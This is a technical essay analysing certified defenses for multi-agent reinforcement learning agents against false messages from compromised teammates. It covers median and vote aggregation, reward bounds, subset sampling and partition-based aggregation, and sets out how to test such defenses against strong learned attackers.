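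The proof gives a narrower range when fewer subsets are contaminated. With single messages (k = 1) and C = 2, six of the eight values are clean, and the median lies between the second and fifth smallest of these six. With pairs (k = 2), the attacker can push the median as far as the average of the two smallest or the two largest of the 15 clean values. A smaller k may therefore be worth considering even when the largest allowed k satisfies the condition.

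### What lies between two good actions

Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle. Eight clean pairs of messages lead to steering 20° left and seven to steering 20° right. The attacker makes all 13 contaminated pairs produce 0°. Sorted from left to right, the values are eight at −20°, thirteen at 0° and seven at 20°, so the median is 0° and the vehicle drives into the obstacle. The range guarantee still holds, because 0° lies between the clean values of −20° and 20°.

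The attack would also have succeeded against a vote on left, right and straight ahead, but the winning action would have had no certificate, so the vehicle could have switched to a fallback.

The median can fail here even without an attacker. If 14 pairs favor left and 14 favor right, the average of the two middle values is again 0°. Chiang and colleagues always use one of the values, such as the 14th smallest, instead of averaging. This keeps the range guarantee and prevents the accident in the even split, but it doesn't stop the attack.

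Robots make this kind of mistake. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot was trained to push a block past an obstacle using 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. A standard imitation method learned the average of the demonstrated actions and pushed the block into the obstacle. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that even policies designed to represent several valid actions may produce actions in the gaps between them.

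Sun and colleagues give more favorable examples, in which 45 mph is safe if honest messages suggest driving at 40 or 50, and a seller's price is reasonable if it stays within the range suggested by honest market data. These examples work if the values in between are about as good as the ends. That isn't always true even of speed, since a car might pass safely behind a crossing truck at 40 and ahead of it at 50, but crash at 45. Sun and colleagues concede that the range may contain unsafe actions "in extreme cases", but obstacles that can be passed on either side are ordinary, and FoodCollector has one in the middle of its map.

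The median is much better suited to InventoryManager. A distributor's penalty is the distance between its stock of three products and the demand for them, so for each product the worst amount in a range is at one end. If every clean pair would lead to a penalty of at most E at a given step, the median's error for each product is at most E, and its total penalty is at most √3 E, about 1.7 times as much, whatever the false messages contain.

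### Combinations that no subset proposed

The factor of √3 arises because the median may take each component from a different subset. Suppose eight clean pairs lead the car to brake to 10 mph and go straight, while seven lead it to continue at 50 mph and swerve 30°. The attacker makes the 13 contaminated pairs produce 50 mph and 0°. The median speed is then 50 mph and the median angle is 0°, so the car drives straight ahead without braking, even though no clean pair produces that combination of speed and angle.

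Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example in which three honest recommendations each divide a budget of 1, as (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The median of each component is 1/6, so half of the budget goes unused.

In Jiang's main test, the median matched one of the proposed actions at only 0.03% of the attacked timesteps. But it was usually close to one of them, with a gap of 13% of the average distance between two proposals. Mixing components from different proposals is therefore mostly harmless when the proposals are similar.

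*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) calls the kind of guarantee the median gives "box validity", because the result lies in a box around the honest vectors. A stricter guarantee keeps the result in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Such a result would meet the budget, since any weighted average of the three recommendations also adds up to 1.

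An agent can achieve this by using its knowledge of which messages led to which action. For each group of C messages that could be false, it takes the convex hull of the actions from subsets that avoid the group. One of these groups contains all the false messages, so a point that lies in every hull also lies in the hull of the clean actions. For actions with d components, such a point always exists if

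$$n\ge(d+1)C+k.$$

Helly's theorem says that a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has a common point if every d + 1 of them do. Any d + 1 groups contain at most (d + 1)C messages, so at least k messages lie outside them if n − (d + 1)C ≥ k. The action computed from k of those remaining messages lies in all d + 1 hulls, so by the theorem all the hulls share a point. With n = 8, C = 2 and k = 2, the condition holds for actions with two components, as in FoodCollector, but not for actions with three.

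Staying within the convex hull doesn't ensure that the agent avoids the obstacle, because going straight is an average of going left and going right. To handle this case, the agent has to pick an action that some subset proposed. *Center Smoothing* (2021), a method for certifying networks with complex outputs, includes a version that picks the output with the smallest median distance to all the outputs. An agent with 28 pairs could use a similar rule. For each proposed action, it finds the smallest distance r within which 14 of the 28 proposals lie, including the action itself, and it takes the action with the smallest r. Only 13 pairs are contaminated, so at least one clean proposal lies within r of the chosen action.

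The agent can calculate r at every step. If r = 0, at least 14 pairs agree exactly, which is the threshold for discrete votes. In the attack at the obstacle, r is 20° for all three directions, so the agent can tell that it has no reliable consensus. Jiang tried two rules that pick an actual proposal. Their success rates were 3.5 to 5 percentage points above the median's, but the differences were not statistically significant.

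### The reward bound

For continuous actions, the reward certificate (Theorem A.3 in the preprint) limits how much return an attack can cost:

$$\min_{\nu}\tilde V_{\nu}(s)\ \ge\ V(s)-\frac{\varepsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\varepsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

V(s) is the average return of the base policy from state s without an attack, and $\tilde V_\nu(s)$ is the average return of the ensemble policy from s under attack ν. The minimum is over all attacks within the limits. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the average return over all policies and states.

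The two remaining constants describe how much the choice of action within the benign range can matter. In any state, two actions in that range differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$ in immediate reward. They also lead to probability distributions over the next state, $P(s'\mid s,a_1)$ and $P(s'\mid s,a_2)$, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest possible value of

$$\int\left|P(s'\mid s,a_1)-P(s'\mid s,a_2)\right|ds'.$$

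This integral is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap at all.

To prove the bound, let G be the largest gap between the two average returns from any state. Both policies choose actions within the range, so one step costs at most $\varepsilon_R$ in immediate reward. The difference in where the actions lead costs at most $\gamma V_{\max}\varepsilon_P$. From the next state onward, the gap is again at most G, discounted by γ. Therefore

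$$G\le\varepsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\varepsilon_P+\gamma G,$$

and solving for G gives the bound. Unlike the reward certificate for discrete actions, it concerns average returns and requires no check of the votes at each step.

The division by 1 − γ makes the bound loose unless $\varepsilon_P$ is very small. With γ = 0.99 and $\varepsilon_P=0.05$, the second term alone allows a loss of 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 4.95 times $V_{\max}$. But returns lie between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce the return by more than $2V_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\varepsilon_P$ is below about 0.02, even when $\varepsilon_R$ is zero. This requires the next-state distributions of any two actions in the range to overlap by at least 99% in every state.

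The first term can also be too large. If the range in some FoodCollector state includes one acceleration that makes the agent touch poison and another that avoids it, $\varepsilon_R$ is at least 1. With γ = 0.99, the bound then allows a loss of at least 100 points, as much as an agent loses in an episode if it never finishes its food.

Sun and colleagues write that the constants are small if the environment is relatively smooth and the benign actions are close together, but this is often wrong for $\varepsilon_P$. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this distance between distributions is at its maximum whenever they don't overlap, however close they are. In an environment with no randomness, two accelerations that move an agent to positions a millimeter apart give $\varepsilon_P=2$, and the allowed loss is $198V_{\max}$.

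Randomness helps only if it is large compared with the effect of the action. If the next position has normally distributed noise, $\varepsilon_P$ stays below 0.02 only when the choice of action shifts the position by less than about 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation. If an agent remembers its past actions, the state in the proof must include that memory. Different actions then lead to different memories, so $\varepsilon_P$ is 2 however noisy the environment is.

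Asadi and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, so nearby outcomes count as similar. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) uses it to bound the loss when one policy imitates another. Similar reasoning limits the median policy's loss to Lw/(1 − γ), where w is the largest distance between two actions in the range and L is the most the base policy's return can change when one action changes by one unit.

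This bound shrinks as honest subsets come closer to agreeing. But L has to be finite and reasonably small, and near an obstacle a tiny change in steering may decide whether the vehicle crashes.

### Whether the constants can be measured

Sun and colleagues suggest measuring $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$ approximately during training, since they don't depend on the attacker. That is true of the exact constants, which cover every state, but a measurement covers only the states the agent visited, and an attacker may steer it into others. If the measurement misses the worst state, the measured constants are too small and the guarantee is too optimistic.

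Training records also lack the necessary actions. They show what happened when the base policy steered left or right, but perhaps never when it went straight. The designer therefore needs a simulator that can return to the same state, so that other actions from the range can be tried there. Estimating $\varepsilon_P$ is harder still. Two samples of continuous states will almost never have a state in common, so a direct count would find no overlap even if the distributions were identical.

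The reward difference $\varepsilon_R$ is easier to estimate than $\varepsilon_P$, and a large value in the simulator is a useful warning. It makes more sense to measure the loss of return directly than to estimate $\varepsilon_P$. As with discrete actions, a designer can estimate this loss by training an opponent to lower the return, but here the opponent picks any action within the benign range at each step rather than picking an honest subset.

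Jiang ran a test of this kind, with attacks that pushed the median as far as the clean range allowed. On a task where a robot arm fits a square nut onto a peg, the arm succeeded in 83.5% of episodes when the attacker chose the direction separately at each timestep. Success fell to 65% when the attacker kept pushing in a consistent direction. Tests should therefore let the opponent plan over many steps, because small deviations within the range can add up.

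## Keeping the number of subsets affordable

Eight messages form 28 pairs, and a small network can run on all of them almost instantly at each step. In larger teams there can be too many subsets to process. The designer then has to use smaller subsets, run only a sample, or divide the messages into groups that don't overlap.

### How fast the number of runs grows

The table shows the number of runs per step when k is the largest subset size that keeps most subsets clean.

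| Messages received (n) | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 28 | 8 | – | – |
| 19 | 92,378 | 11,628 | 969 | 171 | – |
| 29 | 77,558,760 | 4,292,145 | 118,755 | 3,654 | 29 |
| 99 | 5.0 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 9.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.12 × 10⁹ |

The defense needs the most runs against the weakest attackers, because a small C allows a large k. With 29 messages, three of them false, the agent reads five at a time and needs 118,755 runs. If at most one message can be false, it can read 14 at a time but then needs about 78 million runs.

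If the attacker controls a fixed share of the senders, the number of subsets grows polynomially with the size of the team. At a 10% share, k never exceeds six, so the number of subsets grows roughly as n⁶/720, and doubling the team multiplies it by about 64. For example, 99 messages with ten false require 1.12 billion subsets, while 199 messages with twenty false require about 80 billion.

If C stays at one while the team grows, the largest k is just below n/2 and the count is about

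$$\frac{2^n}{\sqrt{\pi n/2}}.$$

The number of runs grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each additional teammate. For any other fixed C, it also grows exponentially at the largest k, but more slowly.

Sun and colleagues argue that the number of subsets is generally small because practical teams are small. It is small in their own tests, which use nine or ten agents, and the table suggests that it stays small up to about twenty.

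### Batching and time limits

The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many of them in one batch. One run of the small FoodCollector network takes about 11,600 multiplications. With a network of that size and a processor doing a trillion multiplications per second, 28 runs (about 330,000 multiplications) would take less than a microsecond, 118,755 runs (1.4 billion) would take 1.4 milliseconds, and 1.12 billion runs (13 trillion) would take 13 seconds.

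A robot that acts ten times per second has at most a tenth of a second per step, and it can't finish the batch until the last message has arrived. The 118,755 runs would fit on such a processor, though perhaps not on one that a small drone can carry, and the 1.12 billion runs would not fit on either.

Sharing work between runs helps a little. All runs use the same history, and each message appears in many subsets, so the agent can compute what the history and each message contribute to the first layer once, then add up the contributions for each subset. This avoids about 60% of the multiplications in the FoodCollector network and would cut the time from 13 seconds to about 5. The later layers still have to run separately for every subset.

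A smaller k helps far more. 99 messages form 156,849 subsets of three but only 4,851 pairs. But if the base policy is a large language model, even 28 runs per decision may be too many.

### Running a random sample of the subsets

For large teams, Sun and colleagues propose drawing D different subsets at random at each step and taking the vote or the median over only those subsets. The guarantee then holds only with some probability.

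Let M be the number of all subsets and Q the number of clean ones. For continuous actions, the median stays within the range of the clean values if more than half of the D sampled subsets are clean. The probability of this follows from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a collection of two kinds of items:

$$P(\text{clean majority})=\sum_{j=\lfloor D/2\rfloor+1}^{D}\frac{\binom{Q}{j}\binom{M-Q}{D-j}}{\binom{M}{D}}.$$

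Each term is the chance of drawing exactly j clean subsets. Sun and colleagues state this as Theorem A.5 in their preprint.

With n = 8, C = 2 and k = 2, there are 15 clean pairs and 13 contaminated ones. If the agent samples five of the 28, the probability of a clean majority is

$$\frac{\binom{15}{3}\binom{13}{2}+\binom{15}{4}\binom{13}{1}+\binom{15}{5}}{\binom{28}{5}}=\frac{56{,}238}{98{,}280}\approx 0.57.$$

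A single random pair is clean with probability 0.54, so five runs are barely better than one. Sun and colleagues write that the probability of a clean majority rises with D, but this is true only among odd values. At D = 4 it is just 0.36, because two clean and two contaminated pairs are not a clean majority. It reaches 0.86 at D = 25 and 1 at D = 27, where leaving out one pair still leaves at least 14 clean ones.

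Sampling therefore saves almost no runs in this example. Five runs would be enough for certainty if each used a single message, because at most two of any five messages are false.

The probability of 0.57 is for a single step. Over a 200-step episode with a new draw at each step, the chance of a clean majority at every step is 0.57²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, and the guarantee fails on average at about 86 of the 200 steps. The sampled version therefore has the same weakness that Sun and colleagues criticize in the image method, and their theorems about the sampled version cover only single steps. They report that small samples still work well in experiments.

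The draw must also be unpredictable. An attacker who knew which five pairs the agent would run could always corrupt two messages that contaminate at least three of those pairs. Reusing one draw for the whole episode would reduce the chance of any failure to 43%, but only if the same two teammates were compromised throughout and the attacker hadn't learned the draw before choosing those teammates.

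### A flaw in the formula for discrete actions

For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues give a different formula (Theorem A.4). Let $u_{\max}$ be the number of votes for the winning action among the D sampled subsets. If $u_{\max}$ is greater than M − Q, the threshold for the full vote, the winner is certainly benign. Otherwise, according to the theorem, it is benign with probability at least

$$p_D=\sum_{j=0}^{u_{\max}-1}\frac{\binom{M-Q}{j}\binom{Q}{D-j}}{\binom{M}{D}}.$$

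This is the chance that a random draw includes fewer than $u_{\max}$ contaminated subsets, in which case at least one vote for the winner must be clean.

The certain case is correct, and it lets the agent stop early. With 28 pairs and C = 2, the agent can run the pairs in any order until some action has 14 votes. If all the pairs agree, that takes 14 runs instead of 28.

The probability is unsound if the agent applies it to the vote it has just counted, because the proof assumes $u_{\max}$ is fixed. In practice, $u_{\max}$ depends on which subsets the agent drew, and the attacker can influence it.

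Suppose the attacker makes all 13 contaminated pairs vote for southwest. The 15 clean pairs scatter their votes over the other eight actions, with at most two votes for each. The agent draws five pairs, and all five vote for southwest. The formula gives

$$1-\frac{\binom{13}{5}}{\binom{28}{5}}\approx 98.7\%$$

as the minimum probability that southwest is benign. But no clean pair votes for southwest, so the probability is zero. Drawing five contaminated pairs is unlikely beforehand, but in this situation a unanimous vote occurs only when it has happened.

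A designer can repair the guarantee by choosing a threshold t before the draw and accepting an action only if it gets at least t votes. The agent can then accept an action that isn't benign only if it has drawn at least t contaminated subsets. The hypergeometric formula gives the probability of drawing that many, whatever the attacker writes. With D = 5 and t = 5, the probability is 1.3% per step. This limits how often the agent accepts a bad action across many draws, but a particular accepted action may still be less than 98.7% likely to be benign.

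Even this error rate is high for a long episode. If the attacker keeps trying, the agent may accept a bad action in an average of 2.6 out of 200 steps.

### How many subsets to sample

The designer can limit the chance of failure over a whole episode by dividing the allowed chance among the steps, because the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the chances for each step. For a total of 1% over 200 steps, each step may fail with probability at most 0.01/200, or 1 in 20,000. This works even if the attacker adapts during the episode, provided that each draw is new and the attacker can't predict it.

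*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the risk in the same way. The method protects federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. One version trains a separate model on each of many random groups of clients and lets the models vote on each test input. Among 100 clients there are 1.73 × 10¹³ possible groups of ten, so the method uses only a sample of them. It computes a lower bound on the share of votes the winner would get from all possible groups, and abstains if the bound is too low. It allows each input a risk of α divided by the number of inputs, which keeps the risk of any false certificate in the whole test set below α.

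For an agent that takes the median, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of D. If a share q of all subsets is clean and q is above one half, then

$$P(\text{no clean majority})\le e^{-2D(q-1/2)^2}.$$

With T steps and a total failure probability of δ, it is therefore enough to sample

$$D\ge\frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{2(q-1/2)^2}$$

subsets per step. The inequality also holds for draws without replacement. The table applies it to n = 99, C = 10, T = 200 and δ = 1%.

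| k | All subsets | Clean share | Subsets to sample per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 89.9% | 32 |
| 2 | 4,851 | 80.7% | 53 |
| 3 | 156,849 | 72.4% | 99 |
| 4 | 3,764,376 | 64.9% | 225 |
| 5 | 71,523,144 | 58.0% | 768 |
| 6 | 1.12 × 10⁹ | 51.9% | about 14,300 |

The sample size given by the formula depends on how far the clean share lies above one half, not on the total number of subsets. That margin is 1.9 percentage points at k = 6 and 30.7 at k = 2. Because the margin is about 16.5 times as large at k = 2, the sample can be about 270 times smaller.

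The largest allowed k is therefore a poor choice for an agent that samples, although Sun and colleagues recommend it in general. Using five messages instead of six loses little information and reduces the number of runs by a factor of nearly 19. Sampling takes little computation with two messages, which is a good choice if two are enough for a sensible decision.

Hoeffding's inequality somewhat overestimates the number of subsets needed. The exact hypergeometric formula gives about 10,900 at k = 6 and 33 at k = 2. Increasing the episode length from 200 to 2,000 steps raises the estimates by only 23%, because D grows with the logarithm of T.

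For discrete actions, the same inequality gives the threshold t. With 200 sampled pairs and a risk of 1 in 20,000 per step, an action needs 71 votes, or about 36%. With 200 subsets of six, it needs 128 votes, or 64%. Honest votes may rarely reach that threshold when the attacker influences nearly half of the votes.

### Putting each message in only one group

The agent can avoid both the huge number of runs and the randomness by dividing the messages into non-overlapping groups. It runs the base policy once on each group and takes the vote or the median of the results. Each false message contaminates exactly one group, so if there are 2C + 1 groups, C false messages always leave a majority clean.

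For n = 99 and C = 10, this takes 21 groups, fifteen with five messages and six with four. At least 11 groups are clean, so 21 runs give a guarantee that would take 1.12 billion runs with all subsets of six. The guarantee holds with certainty at every step, even if the attacker knows the groups in advance.

| n | C | Messages per subset, all subsets | Runs | Messages per group, separate groups | Runs |
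|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 56 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 1 or 2 | 5 |
| 29 | 3 | 5 | 118,755 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| 99 | 1 | 49 | 5.0 × 10²⁸ | 33 | 3 |
| 99 | 10 | 6 | 1.12 × 10⁹ | 4 or 5 | 21 |

Overlapping subsets can be larger, but only by a limited factor. A clean majority requires k to be below n(1 − 2^(−1/C)), while the average group contains n/(2C + 1) messages. The ratio of the two is

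$$(2C+1)\left(1-2^{-1/C}\right),$$

which is 1.5 for C = 1, 1.46 for C = 2 and 1.41 for C = 10. As C increases, it approaches 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Apart from rounding, overlapping subsets can therefore contain only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many messages as separate groups.

The eight-message example shows where this advantage comes from. As in a round-robin tournament, we can arrange the 28 pairs into seven rounds, each of which divides the eight messages into four pairs. The two false messages are paired with each other in exactly one round, which leaves three clean pairs. In each of the other six rounds, they contaminate two pairs and leave two clean. This gives 3 + 6 × 2 = 15 clean pairs out of 28. Overlapping subsets have a clean majority here only because the false messages sometimes fall into the same pair and contaminate one pair instead of two.

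A base policy trained on exactly k messages needs groups of that size. For k = 4, the agent can form 24 groups from 96 of the 99 messages and ignore the other three. The agent then tolerates up to 11 false messages. Sun and colleagues' training loop needs no change because it already trains the policy on random sets of four messages.

Separate groups lose some information about combinations. In one division into 24 groups of four, only 144 of the 4,851 pairs of messages appear together. If the agent has time for more runs, it can divide the messages again at random and pool the results. With ten divisions it makes 240 runs, of which at most 100 are contaminated when C = 10. This takes 15 more runs than the 225 random subsets of the same size listed in the sampling table, but it avoids sampling's 1% chance of failure per episode.

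For discrete actions with a single division into groups, any action with more than C votes is benign, because false messages can supply at most C votes. With 21 groups and C = 10, an action needs 11 votes to meet this threshold. A unanimous vote also guarantees that the agent takes the same action it would have taken without an attack.

Sun and colleagues did not test separate groups in their experiments, so a designer would have to check how well the policy performs with them. Small teams can use every subset, so they have little reason to consider separate groups. With 99 messages, separate groups look clearly better than either alternative.

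### Deep Partition Aggregation

The idea of using separate groups comes from work on poisoned training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against an attacker who can add or remove examples in a classifier's training set. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote, so adding or removing one example changes at most one vote. Wu and colleagues later used the same approach with recorded episodes.

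In an appendix, Levine and Feizi compare this with random subsets. A message, or a training example, appears in the same share of the votes either way, but separate groups don't have the overlaps that waste an attacker's effort. With 60,000 examples, 200 of them altered, and 50 examples per classifier, random subsets would contaminate 15.4% of the votes and separate groups at most 16.7%. The difference is small because two altered examples rarely fall into the same subset. It reaches the factor of about 1.4 only when nearly half of the votes are contaminated.

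Their results also show that adding groups helps only while each group has enough information to favor the right answer. On MNIST, with 1,200 groups of about 50 images each, single classifiers were right 77% of the time and their vote 95.9%. With 3,000 groups, the single classifiers fell to 49.5% and the vote to 93.4%, but the median number of tolerated insertions or deletions rose from 448 to 509. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of groups from 50 to 250 reduced both the vote's accuracy, from 70% to 56%, and the median number of tolerated changes, from 9 to 5.

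*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit of this kind. If a task takes k clean examples to learn, the number of poisoned examples that any defense can tolerate is roughly proportional to the size of the training set divided by k. If the conjecture is true, splitting the training set into separate parts is optimal up to a constant factor. The conjecture concerns training data, but the same reasoning suggests that an agent that needs k of its n messages to decide can't tolerate many more than n/k false ones.

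Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, divided the pixels of an image into separate groups and trained a model for each. This is closer to the case of messages because the groups divide a classifier's inputs. On CIFAR-10, certifying a prediction took 7.3 milliseconds with 115 models, compared with 5.4 seconds for an improved version of randomized ablation with 100,000 random selections.

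With a plain vote, the median guarantee was 11 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, compared with 10 on both for randomized ablation. A second round of voting between the two leading answers raised the medians to 13 and 12, with somewhat lower accuracy than randomized ablation. Speed is therefore the clearer advantage. Training took about ten times as long on one machine because each group had its own model, but an agent with interchangeable messages can use the same network for all groups.

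Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried overlapping groups. These were at best slightly better than random separate groups and often worse than carefully chosen ones. Finding the best certificate for them is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) avoids this difficulty by reusing each part of the data in several classifiers according to a fixed scheme. Its certificate remains deterministic, as does the certificate for an agent that pools several divisions of its messages.

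### Choosing the groups

How the designer forms the groups can matter as much as their size. In the pixel experiments, spreading each group's pixels evenly across the image increased certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups. A team of robots could similarly put teammates from different parts of the map into the same group, so each group has a broad view.

In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) do something similar for federated learning. They use each client's first model update to estimate what sort of data it holds, then mix clients with different data in each group. In their image tests, this tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping. They decided against overlapping groups because training so many models takes a lot of computation and because the sampled version can have low certified accuracy even against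 a few attackers.

If the server groups clients by the content of their updates instead of at random, a malicious client can alter its update and so change how the honest clients are grouped, which may affect more than one model. The certificate in *CARVY-FL* counts only one affected group per malicious client. *Deep Partition Aggregation* avoids the problem by assigning each training example to a part based on that example alone.

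For the same reason, an agent that groups messages by content is no longer guaranteed to take the same action as it would without an attack. It keeps the weaker guarantee that its action is benign. However the attacker influences the grouping, C false messages can be in at most C groups, and every other group contains only honest messages. The agent can therefore form varied groups using the positions that teammates report, even if some are false.

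### Ensembles of policies in federated reinforcement learning

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trained models on overlapping groups of clients, in principle every possible group of size k. *FLCert* extended this work with a version that uses non-overlapping groups and assigns clients to them by a fixed function of their user IDs. With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and 500 groups, this version had a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST.

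In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) apply the idea to agents that train a policy together. They divide the agents into K separate groups and train one policy per group. At deployment, all K policies propose an action. If actions are discrete, the majority wins, and a lead of more than twice the number of malicious agents guarantees that the action is the same as it would be without an attack. If actions are continuous, the ensemble takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals.

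For continuous actions with n′ malicious agents, where n′ is less than K/2, an attack can move the chosen action by at most

$$\frac{2w(K-n')}{K-2n'},$$

where w is the largest distance between a proposal and the chosen action before the attack. With five groups and two malicious agents, the limit is 6w. It is useful only if the policies nearly agree to begin with.

The main experiments use many more malicious agents than these theorems cover. With five groups, the guarantees cover at most two malicious agents. By default, the experiments set K to 5 and make 9 of the 30 agents malicious, so the attacker may have an agent in every group. The ensemble still performed well. On a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a new attack by Fang and colleagues reduced the return of a single jointly trained policy from 500 to 101.4, even though its training used a rule designed to resist malicious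 updates. An ensemble using the same rule within each group kept a return of 500.

When the groups used plain averaging instead, the ensemble remained vulnerable. The good results therefore depended on both the vote and the rule within each group, and the theorems alone can't explain them. This ensemble also protects the policies only during training. All K policies read the same inputs at deployment, so a false message sent then could mislead all of them.

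## Testing the defense against attackers and other defenses

The certificates don't show how well the agent acts on honest messages or what happens when the attacker exceeds the assumed limits. For discrete actions, they also don't show how often the winning action will get enough votes. The designer can learn these things only from experiments, and the results depend on which attacker they test and what they measure.

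### What a sound test includes

A designer should run four agents in the same simulator. One reads all its messages with no defense, one uses the ensemble policy, and one uses the base policy on a single random subset of the messages. The fourth has never received messages, even in training, and its return sets a floor. If the defended agent's return falls below the floor under attack, it would do better without messages. If its return is no higher than the floor when nobody is attacking, it gains nothing from its teammates' messages, so there is no benefit in making it robust to false ones.

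The attacker has to train against the defended agent itself. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, show that random noise can be a misleading test. They trained one team to withstand noise in its messages, and it did well when tested with noise. But against new learned attackers, its success rate fell by 0.87 in one version of Hallway, a task in which several agents must reach a goal at the same time.

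The damage also depends on how the attacker learns. In two other tasks, Yuan and colleagues gave two learning methods the same limit of 500,000 samples. Both produced attacks far more damaging than noise, but the method that divided the attacker into cooperating parts, one for each sender, did more damage than the other.

The threat model lets the attacker know everything, so the attacker in the test should see the honest messages, the victim's history and the votes. It should also choose which C senders to corrupt. An attacker with access to the network can calculate how strongly the victim's action depends on each message and falsify the most influential ones, which usually does more harm than picking senders at random. If the designer's assumptions allow it, the attacker should also be able to switch senders during the episode.

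Voting makes it harder for an attacker to learn by trial and error. Suppose a false message moves five of 28 votes toward a bad action but leaves the winner unchanged. The victim's return stays the same, so the attacker can't tell that the message had any effect. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker got too little feedback. The designer can address this by rewarding the attacker for every vote it moves, or by searching directly for false messages at each step. With eight messages, C = 2 and nine actions, there are 28 pairs of senders to corrupt and eight actions to promote instead of the current one. The designer can therefore run 224 searches, each for the two false messages that win the most votes for the promoted action.

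The designer should train several attackers against each defended policy and report the lowest return, because a real attacker would use its best attack. If five attackers reduce the return to −60, −62, −65, −70 and −110, the designer should report −110 rather than the average of about −73. The designer should then run the strongest attacker again on new episodes, because the worst of several noisy measurements tends to exaggerate the damage.

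Tests should vary C from zero to beyond the certified limit. For eight messages read in pairs, the number of clean pairs falls from 15 at C = 2 to 10 at C = 3 and 6 at C = 4. A defense whose return drops slowly over this range is safer than one whose return collapses at C = 3, even if both have the same certificate.

For discrete actions, the test should record the share of steps at which the winning action passes the vote threshold, both with and without an attack. Two agents may earn the same return under attack even though one is certified at 95% of steps and the other at 20%. The second agent's return depends much more on the attacker having been weak. For continuous actions, a clean majority makes the range guarantee hold at every step, so the test should instead record the width of the range of honest recommendations.

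Sun and colleagues don't report the share of certified steps for any task, although they note that the agent can easily check the condition at every step. Yu and colleagues, who later compared the method with their own, report only how long the agents took to finish. How often the discrete certificate applies in practice is therefore unknown.

### The original experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the ensemble with k = 2 in FoodCollector and InventoryManager, against one, two and three false messages sent to a single victim. They compared it with an undefended policy and with adversarial training against two learned attackers. They averaged the results over five random seeds and showed the performance of an agent without communication as a lower reference point.

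Each task had simple attackers and learned ones. The simple attacker in FoodCollector fills its message with random values of 1 and −1, the ends of the valid range. In InventoryManager, the simple attackers distort the demand that the hacked distributor observed. Suppose its buyers requested 14, 13 and 3 units of the three products. One attacker shuffles these numbers. Another swaps the highest and the lowest, reporting 3, 13 and 14. A third mirrors each number around their average of 10, reporting 6, 7 and 17.

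The learned attackers, like the victim, trained with PPO, and their reward was the negative of the victim's. In FoodCollector, the attacker could send any numbers in the valid range. In InventoryManager, it could choose how to divide the demand among the products but had to keep the true total, so a distributor with 30 requests could not report 300. This limit probably makes the undefended policy look better than it is. A policy that reads every message could react strongly to an extreme number, whereas the median would still lie in the honest range.

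The undefended policy lost much of its return under attack, and learned attackers sometimes pushed it below the floor. With one or two false messages, the ensemble's return was similar to its return without an attack. With three, it still did better than both alternatives, although only 10 of 28 message pairs in FoodCollector and 15 of 36 in InventoryManager contain no false message. The ensemble also kept a higher and steadier return than the undefended policy when Sun and colleagues trained both with QMIX instead of PPO.

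These results are good evidence that the method helps against attackers of moderate strength. Sun and colleagues also say that the learned attack can be regarded as the worst case, because reinforcement learning can in theory find the best attack. But their attacker chooses its messages based only on the hacked agent's own observation. It doesn't see the honest messages or the votes, so it can't tell how the honest pairs are divided or which action it could make win the vote. They call it a white-box attacker because it knows the victim's reward, but the threat model allows an attacker to know much more.

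In a workshop poster, Sun and colleagues separate the test settings where the guarantee holds from those where it doesn't. The number of false messages determines this for continuous actions, but for discrete actions with two false messages (C = 2), the winning action also needs 14 of the 28 votes at each step. A steady return at C = 2 in discrete FoodCollector may therefore have come from certified actions or from attackers that failed to exploit uncertified ones.

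Five seeds are also few for a safety test. If one training run in five produced a policy with a serious weakness, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the five runs produced one (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Adversarial training did no better than no defense. Sun and colleagues suggest this was because there were too many agents, the victim couldn't know which messages would be false, and the changes to the messages were too large. With eight teammates, the two that send false messages can be any of 28 pairs, and each can send anything, so adapting to one attack may teach an agent little about the next.

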